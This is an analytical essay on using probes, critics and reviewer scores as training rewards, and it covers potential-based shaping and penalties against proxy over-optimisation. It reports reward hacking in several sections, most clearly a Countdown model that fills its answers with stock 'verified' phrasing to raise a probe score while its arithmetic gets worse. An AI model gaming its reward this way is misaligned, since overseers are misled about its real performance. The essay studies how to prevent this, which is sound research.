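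A robot's own policy may also contain useful concepts. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, presented at ICML 2026, reports an attempt to use sparse-autoencoder features from Octo-Base, a robot-control policy. The features were related to the stage of the task and, in a small pilot, to its outcome. At each point, the researchers generated several short action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature score, without training the policy on the features.

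The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot did no better with them. It succeeded in one of four simulated episodes, each with a different random seed. Choosing sequences at random and choosing them by randomly selected features also led to one success each. A manually designed sampler succeeded three times, and the unmodified policy succeeded all four times.

Four episodes are too few to rank the methods. If the manual sampler and the feature scores were equally good, a gap at least as large in the sampler's favour would appear about a quarter of the time. The unmodified policy never failed, so the test also left no room for improvement. The clearest result is that the feature score can rise a lot without making success more likely.

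### Training a model to correct its own claims

Checking a factual claim may require a web search, which is too slow and expensive to run on every output in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and advertises its commercial platform in the paper's online summary, so the company has a financial interest in the method.

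The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model with 12 billion parameters, which wrote long answers full of factual claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, checked about 5 million of these claims and marked 23% as unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to correct or retract such claims. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes to predict Gemini's labels and used them in this sequence:

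1. A localisation probe marks the words that make up each factual claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. The policy decides whether to keep, correct or retract the flagged claim, and writes a short comment.
4. One probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. The score estimates the probability that the comment resolves the error, and it supplies the reward.

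During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text. The policy could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how its own activations represented the same text.

Prasad and colleagues also limited what the policy could gain from a high probe score. An unreadable comment earned −0.2, and a vague one earned nothing. Other scores had to lie between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions earned less than good corrections because they are easier to write. The program adjusted the reward for retractions to keep them at about 40% of the total.

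Computing the rewards for the first 300 of the 360 training steps cost about $3,800, while web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,000. Probes also worked better than asking Gemma for a score. When Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 comments by the untrained model, those with the highest probe scores handled the error correctly about 34% of the time, compared with 22% for those Gemma rated highest. In an earlier version of the project, they trained a policy on Gemma's own ratings, and it hallucinated more.

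### What the 58% reduction consists of

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depends on the probes continuing to run while the model writes. In the full system, the policy writes 32 comments on each flagged claim, the probes help choose one, and the program inserts it into the answer. These averages, calculated from the published results of three runs, show where the reduction comes from:

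| Set-up | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 |
| Trained model without inserted comments | 15.8 |
| Trained model with inserted comments | 9.6 |
| The same, after counting successful corrections and retractions | 7.4 |

The trained model makes 10% fewer unsupported claims when it writes without help. Another 35 percentage points of the reduction come from an in-context effect, in which earlier comments change what the model writes next. For example, correcting a wrong date early can prevent later claims that depend on it. The last 12.5 points come from correcting or retracting claims.

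Much of the in-context effect does not require training. Goodfire reports that inserting comments from the untrained model gives a 24.9% reduction from this effect alone. The untrained model's total reduction in the same system is about 31%, so probe rewards and the choice among 32 comments account for the remaining 27 points or so. That choice adds only a little, so training accounts for most of those 27 points.

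The direct reduction consists mostly of retractions. In the full system, the policy corrected about 22% of the hallucinations that the probes caught and retracted about 36%. A retracted claim stays in the answer, followed by a warning such as a suggestion to check the source. The warning helps the reader but does not supply the correct information.

Training also made the model worse at keeping correct claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged. When inserting comments, the untrained model kept about 38% of these claims, while the trained model kept almost none and wrongly disputed about 0.9 correct claims per answer. The reward helps to explain this change, because the model earned nothing for keeping a claim, and the probes that scored its comments were trained only on claims marked as unsupported. The 58% figure already subtracts these mistakes.

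In about 3% of answers, a wrong comment near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, the policy wrote that it did not know of a real US Supreme Court case the user had asked about, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Who judged the hallucinations?

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the final answers, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels consistent by construction. If Gemini tends to approve a certain kind of false correction, the probes may have learned to reward it, and the final evaluation would count it as a success. The 58% is therefore the reduction in errors that Gemini identified.

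The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches, but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. An agreement rate, especially on comments written after training, would show how much of the reduction to trust.

Other tests make some simple forms of exploitation unlikely. Without inserted comments, the trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, though that test relies on the same judge.

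### A probe that failed as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a very different result in a small Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 97, 46 and 11 can reach 62 with 97 − 46 + 11. A program checks every answer exactly and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if there is no readable answer.

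They first trained the model on this check, then built a probe that read the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, so a randomly chosen correct attempt had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

When the probe's score was the only reward, performance fell sharply. Over 100 steps, the probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the measure labelled accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Both scores rose or stayed level for about the first 30 steps, then diverged. The accuracy figures probably include the 0.1 for readable wrong answers, because accuracy on separate test problems fell from 55.0% to 23.6%.

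A second run started from a model that had only learned to imitate solutions. The probe's score rose from 0.47 to 0.93 within 30 steps and then to 0.99. Accuracy on the test problems fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

Yeung and Ramaswamy trace the second collapse to stock phrases. They counted how many kinds of phrase each output contained, such as "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the answer. Among outputs from the model trained on the exact check, 15% had at least three kinds, and the count had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. The phrases weakly predicted correctness, and the probe could learn this. After training on the probe's score, every output had at least three kinds, and the correlation was 0.03.

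This is an example of causal Goodhart. Good solutions had often contained these phrases, but writing them did not improve the arithmetic. One output used all four of its numbers to calculate (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, when the target was 25.

In the first run, the model exploited the reward differently, by writing many answers in a row, so the stock phrases do not explain both collapses. Even in the second run, the evidence that the phrases caused the high scores is indirect. A more direct test would be to remove the phrases, leave the mathematics unchanged, and score the outputs again, much as Tiwari and colleagues did with a process critic.

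Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that, after training on the probe's score, the direction the probe measures could be used to control the model's accuracy. To test this, they compared pushing the activations along that direction with pushing them in a random direction. Before training, the difference in accuracy was small or negative. Afterwards, at one push strength, accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher with the probe's direction. But most of that gap came from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. With fewer than 100 test cases, this is weak evidence that training made the direction control accuracy.

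### The same probe in other roles

The probe was still useful when the policy did not train on its score directly. Yeung and Ramaswamy compared several designs:

| Use of the probe | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among 16 finished attempts | 54.9% | 67.0% |
| Replace the exact check, starting from the model trained on that check | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Replace the exact check, starting from the imitation model | 29.0% | 7.3% |
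| Multiply the result of the exact check | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Select which attempts to learn from | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Serve as a baseline | Not run | Not run |

Using the probe as a selector improved accuracy by 12.1 points without changing the policy. Multiplication improved it by 2.8 points and selecting training attempts by 1.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted only one attempt per problem. Their larger sample contained many attempts at the same problems, so those attempts were not independent.

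With multiplication, the reward is

exact check × probe score

A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that this cap blocks the exploit, and training did remain stable. But if every attempt in a group is readable and wrong, only the probe makes their rewards differ. The training method Yeung and Ramaswamy used keeps those differences small, but GRPO would enlarge them, as it does with a reviewer's lightly weighted scores.

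In the design that used the probe to select training attempts, the policy wrote eight attempts, and the program kept the four with the highest probe scores. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which suggests that the probe changed how the policy wrote even though the exact check still supplied the rewards. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of outputs contained no complete answer.

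The baseline design would subtract the average probe score of the other attempts from each attempt's exact reward. As with other baselines, the average update should still favour correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code but never ran the experiment, so they have no evidence on whether it makes training faster or more stable.

They conclude that a probe is safer when the training update gives the policy less access to it. Their results fit that rule, but Prasad and colleagues trained directly on probe scores without a similar collapse, so access alone does not determine whether a probe reward fails.

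### Why did one probe reward hold?

The two projects differ in many ways, and neither isolates the cause:

| | Hallucination project | Countdown project |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Examples behind the reward probes | About 628,000 graded comments | Attempts at a few hundred problems |
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Original model, frozen | Latest policy, reloaded each round |
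| Training steps | 360 | 100 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Judge of success | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exact program |

The training examples probably explain part of this. The Countdown probe learned from attempts in which correct answers and stock phrases tended to occur together. Its training data had no balanced set of wrong answers that used the phrases and correct answers that didn't. In the hallucination project, 73% of the graded corrections were failed fixes written in the same format as the successful ones, so the format alone could not identify a good correction. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on solutions rewritten in neutral prose, but did not test this.

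Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen reader with preventing the policy from evading the probes. Yeung and Ramaswamy also call their reader frozen, but they replaced it with the latest policy each round. The probe's weights stayed the same while the activations it read changed, so the same text could receive a different score later in training. This threatens concept stability, the property that a measured concept keeps the same meaning as the policy changes.

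Freezing the reader may still matter less than it seems. In both projects, the same model read all the attempts being compared, so updates favoured high-scoring text and did not directly favour changes to the reader. Stock phrases might therefore have got undeserved high scores from a permanently frozen reader too. In the hallucination project, the policy successfully corrected or retracted about 55% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, whether comments were chosen using the trained policy's activations or the original model's. A reader that changed during training might have worked there too.

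The Countdown reward failed within 100 training steps and the other lasted for 360, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference by itself. But the Countdown project used a learning rate ten times higher, which generally allows larger changes per step.

Its KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, was also weaker. Prasad and colleagues gave the penalty 20 times the weight, although their formula differed and they updated the reference model during training. On ordinary answers, their trained policy stayed close to the original, with an average KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token. That measurement does not show how far the policy moved when writing comments, where the probe supplied the reward. The limits on vague, unreadable and extremely high-scoring comments may also have helped.

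The contrast is less certain because the projects measured success differently. The exact check in Countdown could expose any false solution that the probe rewarded, while Gemini could expose only those probe mistakes that it did not share. There is good evidence that the hallucination policy did not collapse into text that Gemini would reject. Without inserted comments or a choice among several samples, the share of caught hallucinations that the policy handled successfully rose from 17% to 52%. The policy could still have learned a subtler exploit that Gemini also accepts.

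The policies also differed in how easily they could earn the reward through the intended behaviour. In the first 60 training steps, correct retractions rose from about 13% to 50% of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Admitting uncertainty is a simple response that suits many false claims, and Gemini counted it as a real improvement. In Countdown, every problem needs different arithmetic, but the same stock phrases earn the reward on all of them. The probe reward may have kept working in the hallucination project partly because a useful behaviour was easier to learn than an exploit.

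An easy way to test one of these explanations would be to repeat the Countdown run with the starting model as a fixed reader. If the policy still filled its answers with stock phrases and solved fewer problems, changes in the reader during training could not be the main cause. Training another probe on examples that separate style from correctness would then test whether better data prevents the collapse.

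## Adding a signal without changing which policy is best

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure prompted a theorem, published in 1999, on how to add a helper reward safely. The theorem lets developers add even a badly wrong score without changing which policy earns the most real reward, but it does not guarantee that training will find that policy.

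### Why circling pays

Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal, earns 0.01 for every metre it gains, and earns 1 for arriving. Riding straight there earns 1 in bonuses and 1 for arriving, a total of 2. If it instead rides in a circle that takes it from 100 metres away to 80 and back, each lap earns 0.2 on the way in and loses nothing on the way out. Ten laps earn as much as riding straight to the goal, and eleven earn more.

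Circling brings no net reward if the penalty for riding away from the goal equals the reward for riding closer, because the +0.2 and −0.2 from each lap then cancel. The designer can arrange this by giving each position a number, called its potential, and rewarding the change in that number. Here the potential is −0.01 times the distance to the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tried both kinds of bonus on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal through the only gap in a wall or in a line of lava. They discounted later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counted for γ^t of its face value, with γ = 0.99. With a bonus for progress alone, stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeating this forever is worth

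0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99^6) ≈ 2.0

which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the agents went round in loops in almost every test episode. When the bonus was a difference of potentials based on the same distances, 17 of 20 runs learned at least part of the task.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a shaping reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged if it has the form

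F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential, s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. For three steps, with Φ₀ as the potential at the start, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. For an episode of T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential at the end is zero, the total is −Φ(start), which the policy cannot influence because the start comes before its first action. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

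The score from the coding agent's reviewer can serve as the potential. Suppose the reviewer scores a bug at 0.2 before the agent starts, the potential drops to zero when the attempt ends, and there is no discounting. In one attempt the score rises to 0.5 and then 0.9, so the shaping rewards are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9. In another it goes to 0.1 and then 0.3, so the rewards are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.3. Both attempts total −0.2. If a confident comment impresses the reviewer, the agent gets a higher reward immediately, but the final shaping reward cancels the gain.

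The proof holds even if the reviewer is wrong, provided that Φ is a fixed function of the state and γ is the same discount that applies to the real reward. In tasks that never end, Φ must also be bounded, so that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. A critic that reads the prompt and all of the output so far meets the first requirement.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other bonus based on individual steps is safe in every environment. Other bonuses can be safe in a particular environment, but the developer has to know something about that environment to show that they are.

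### If the final score stays in the reward

Suppose the company rewards each rise in the reviewer's score but forgets the deduction at the end. These rewards then add up to the final score minus the first. The company has in effect rewarded the agent for finishing with a high reviewer score, which an agent can over-optimise.

A recent method for language models has this gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to judge how coherent and economical a solution's reasoning is. They used this "thinking reward" to grade correct answers:

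reward = correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × thinking score)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the thinking score lies between 0 and 1. The paper presents a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, and the proof treats the thinking score as a potential. But the proof sets the potential to zero at the question, and its final sum still contains the thinking score of the finished response. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which the state halfway through a solution does not determine.

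The theorem therefore does not apply, and a simple example contradicts the claim. Two policies that are always correct are equally good under the original reward. If their thinking scores are 0.9 and 0.5, their new rewards are 0.98 and 0.90, so the second is no longer optimal. A less accurate policy can also receive a higher new reward. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a thinking score of 0.1 receives 0.738, while one that is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.9 receives 0.784.

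Under this formula, a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns at least 0.8, so the policy that maximises the reward must have at least 80% of the best achievable accuracy. In training, adding the thinking reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.0%, compared with 44.0% when the reward depended only on correctness.

The starting potential, at the other end of the sum, must also be outside the policy's control. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code that crops or enlarges them. The model had to give a short answer just before it used the code and another afterwards, and each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores, accuracy rose quickly but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the model writing its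 answer early in its reasoning, where both short answers could copy it. Rewarding the second score minus the first removed the benefit of answering early, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for the sum.

The model writes some of its reasoning before the first answer, so it can influence the score against which improvement is measured. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns +2, while two right answers earn 0. Training could therefore teach the model to give a wrong answer first. High final accuracy does not rule this out, since the model would still finish with the right answer.

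### Baseline, forecast or reward

A critic that serves only as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, however bad its scores are. The proof takes one line. If b(s) is the baseline in state s and π(a|s) is the probability of action a, the baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) × ∇log π(a|s) × b(s) = b(s) × ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π × ∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to one. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action the policy chooses there.

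Bootstrapping uses a critic's forecast in place of later rewards, so the critic's errors bias the update. Suppose that after ten steps the coding agent reaches a state from which 30% of attempts pass the tests, but the critic predicts 90%. Bootstrapping from that state credits the first ten steps with 0.9 instead of 0.3, so the update favours states that the critic overrates. This bias shrinks if the critic keeps learning from real test results, whereas adding the critic's score to the reward changes the objective.

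Potential-based shaping is the exception, and it turns out to be closely related to a baseline. By the same cancellation as before, the shaping rewards from any state to the end of the episode add up to −Φ of that state. If the program credits each step with the rewards that follow it, and waits for the real result, the credit without discounting is

test result − Φ(current state)

The program would get the same number by using the reviewer's score as a baseline. This equivalence also means shaping cannot solve the cold start in this kind of training. If every attempt fails, the reviewer's scores add noise to individual updates, but their average effect is zero.

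Shaping can have a larger effect when the program bootstraps. An untrained critic does not predict that later deductions will cancel the agent's bonuses, so the bonuses look like real gains and steer the agent towards states with a high potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned to predict the deductions, these predictions cancel the bonuses and the updates are the same as without shaping. Bahrpeyma recounts that in the simplest bootstrapping methods, shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's value estimates at Φ instead of zero. Shaping therefore works mostly through a temporary bias, which speeds up learning only if the potential steers the agent in a useful direction.

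### Good and bad potentials in practice

The navigation experiments show how much this direction matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. The agents saw only a patch of the grid around them, either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. On the lava task, with ten runs for each combination, the results were:

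| | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success during training, 7 × 7 view | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Average success during training, 5 × 5 view | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Early episodes ending in lava, 7 × 7 view | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| Early episodes ending in lava, 5 × 5 view | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the unshaped agents mainly struggled to find the gap, and this potential leads through it. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one. The straight-line potential often points at the lava and had no detectable benefit.

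The early deaths happen because the theorem requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise towards zero at the goal. Halfway there, a step into the lava raises the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward, so dying is never the best choice, but an agent that has rarely reached the goal has not learned this yet. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential next to the lava as a warning, but this made the jump to zero larger and did not improve learning.

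On the wall task with the smaller view, every unshaped run learned, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. An agent that stands still at the starting distance earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step, and in the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones. The researchers raised the potential by 1 in every state except the terminal one so that standing still would lose reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

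These failures are consistent with the theorem. It guarantees that the bonuses preserve the ranking of all policies, but every real training run stops at some point, and the bonuses affect which policy it has reached by then. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make the same distinction in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, which proposes using a language model's estimate of progress as the potential. On a three-state problem, they found that even absurd potentials, about 20 times the size of the real reward, left the best policy unchanged, but they warn that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Their only training experiment cannot show how well the method works, because they switched shaping off to avoid running the language model at every step.

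### Correcting a process critic's scores

Most process critics were not designed as potentials, and adding up their raw scores can reward padding, as the runs on mathematics problems showed. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, propose a simple correction, which subtracts the average step score of a solution from each of its steps:

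corrected score = step score − average step score in that solution

The corrected step scores always add up to zero. Suppose a correct solution has four good steps, each worth +1, and earns 1 for its answer, so its raw total is 5. A wrong solution with eight good steps and two bad ones, each worth -1, has a raw total of 6. After the correction, the correct solution's total is 1 and the wrong solution's is 0.

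Forbes and colleagues also adapt a second method, which changes the critic's scores only where they would alter the ranking. It raises all correct solutions to the same total and keeps every wrong solution below them. They applied both methods to the VersaPRM data, which contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total reward. The figures are shares of all solutions:

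| Reward | Correct, highest total | Correct, lower total (false negative) | Wrong, highest total (false positive) | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw critic | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Second method | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% figure for false negatives looks worse than it is, because a correct solution counts as a false negative whenever any other solution to the same question has a higher total, even if that solution is also correct. The false positives are more worrying, because they are only 3.2% of all solutions but 30% of those with the highest total. Some may come from questions with no correct solution in the data, but Forbes and colleagues do not report how many such questions there were.

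Delta stopped the collapse in Gao, Xu and colleagues' training runs but still left false positives. Its total reward includes the first step's score, which depends on what the policy writes. A wrong solution therefore earns 1 if its first step is good, and a correct solution earns 0 if its first step is bad.

The zeros for the two corrected versions follow from their formulas, so any dataset would produce them. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing solutions and did not train a policy, so the table does not show whether either method improves learning.

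The first method seems to have a problem. If the training program gives each solution a single total, the corrected critic scores add up to zero and have no effect. If the program credits each step only with rewards from that step onward, the critic does affect training, but the incentive to raise its score also returns. Suppose a solution has two steps and the first scores +1. If the second also scores +1, subtracting the average of 1 gives the second step a corrected score of 0. If the second scores −1, the average is 0 and its corrected score is −1. The program therefore pushes the policy to raise the critic's score on the second step. The first step's corrected score changes by the opposite amount, which keeps the total at zero, but it comes too early to count towards the second step.

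Earlier versions of this correction avoided the problem by deducting each bonus at a later step. This is difficult in long episodes, because a later deduction has to be larger to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction about 23,000 times its size. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several policy-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of the earlier methods did better than the uncorrected bonus, even though that bonus can change the best policy, but the original form of the second method did. This form lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions as long as the best action stays the best according to the agent's own critic, so its guarantee depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

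### Potentials that change during training

The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a company may want to retrain its reviewer as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to changing potentials in 2012. The cancellation still works if the program uses the same version of the potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves. Suppose the reviewer's score for a state is 0.5 before retraining and 0.8 afterwards. If the program adds 0.5 when the agent arrives and subtracts 0.8 when it leaves, the agent loses 0.3 only because the reviewer was retrained. Keeping the reviewer fixed during each attempt avoids this.

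Hounwanou and colleagues' method breaks this rule in another way. Their potential measures progress towards the current subgoal, such as picking up a key. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives the rise in that subgoal's potential, but the next step starts from the new subgoal's potential, which may be close to zero. The shaping reward never subtracts this drop, so the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. Their proof does not account for this, and the three-state check could not reveal it because it had no subgoals. Including the switch to the new subgoal in the shaping reward would restore the cancellation.

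In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn the potential during training. A small vision-language model looks at pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal, and a second model learns a score from these judgements. The potential is zero at the end of an episode and otherwise lies between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the step that reaches it always brings a net gain. Whenever they retrain the potential, they recalculate the shaping rewards for all the stored experience the agent learns from.

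Bahrpeyma explains that the recalculation has to cover both terms of each reward, because the terms no longer cancel if a program updates Φ(s′) but keeps an old Φ(s). Updating both gives a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the agent then faces a series of slightly different learning problems, and the theorem does not show that learning will converge. If the potential depends on the agent's own past behaviour, the agent's actions can also affect later potentials, including those at the start of later episodes, and Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in the original task "does not follow".

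Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on simulated robot tasks. They argue that inaccurate judgements can make shaping less helpful but do not risk a worse final policy. This is true of the best policy in theory, but the policy a developer actually gets can be worse, as in the navigation runs where the agent never learned.

### What group normalisation does to the guarantee

When GRPO compares attempts by their total rewards, exact potential-based shaping adds the same −Φ(start) to every attempt in the group. Subtracting the group mean removes this term, so the reviewer has no effect on training.

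However, even small departures from the exact form can do harm. Suppose the program omits the final deduction for attempts that hit the forty-step limit. In a group where every attempt fails the tests, normalisation then turns the undeducted amounts into full-sized advantages, just as it does with a lightly weighted reviewer score.

Normalising individual step rewards can also make training favour longer attempts. Suppose two failed attempts take 10 and 30 steps, and each has a total shaping reward of −0.2. The average reward over the 40 steps is −0.01. Subtracting it from every step adds 0.1 to the short attempt's total and 0.3 to the long one's, so the totals become −0.1 and +0.1.

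The second method of Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues does give GRPO something to learn from when every attempt fails, because it keeps some of the differences between the critic's scores for wrong solutions. But the policy can then learn to exploit the critic's errors before it finds a correct solution. A company that wants its reviewer to help with the cold start has to accept some of this risk, but can reduce it by fading out the reviewer's reward once the agent begins to pass the tests.

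## Keeping the signal tied to real outcomes during training

Exact potential-based shaping adds nothing to a GRPO update, so a company that wants its reviewer to help must let the reviewer's mistakes influence training to some extent. The company can limit the damage by using real test results to decide how far the policy may move, to keep retraining the reviewer, or to overrule its score.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

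A learned score is most reliable on the kind of behaviour its builders checked. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this idea. In its terms, a score is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

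By this definition, a coding agent over-optimises the reviewer without hacking it if its success rate rises from 20% to 35% and then falls to 28%. The condition on the proxy is much weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues set for an unhackable proxy, which requires that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers and are trained to raise average speed, a proxy for short journey times. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. After training, the self-driving cars blocked a motorway slip road. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars behind them on the slip road waited indefinitely.

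Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved:

χ² = average of (new frequency ÷ old frequency − 1)

The frequencies describe how often each situation and action occurs, and the average is over the new policy's behaviour. If g is the rise in the proxy, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the starting policy, then

rise in true reward ≥ [ g − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ] ÷ r

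The subtracted term is the largest rise the proxy's errors alone could produce after that much movement. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training.

They prefer chi-squared to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, two policies gained at least 10 points from enormous errors with KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015, but both have a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

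They measure how far the policy moves from the reference policy in the situations it reaches as well as the actions it takes. The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes in action can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The difference between the two measures disappears for a chatbot that writes a single response, but it matters for a coding agent that takes forty steps.

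The table gives true rewards, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
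| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

The chi-squared penalty achieved most of the possible gain in traffic and glucose control but only about a tenth of it in the pandemic task. For the language model, it beat the KL penalty by 0.13, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by comparing true rewards, which a company can do only if it can measure them.

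### Preparing for the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the starting policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one, which gives the bound

rise in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

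In the example with a χ² of 1.44, this bound guarantees a rise of 0.40 instead of 0.35. However, both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement for any more policies. If r is only 0.3, meeting that condition requires the proxy to rise by at least 95% of the most that the movement could produce.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, because they trained on the worst-case reward itself. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Their policies had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

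One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. It performed worse when the true reward included features missing from training.

They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r, and settled on values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several. The coding company could roughly estimate r by running the tests on a few hundred of the starting agent's attempts and comparing the results with the reviewer's scores.

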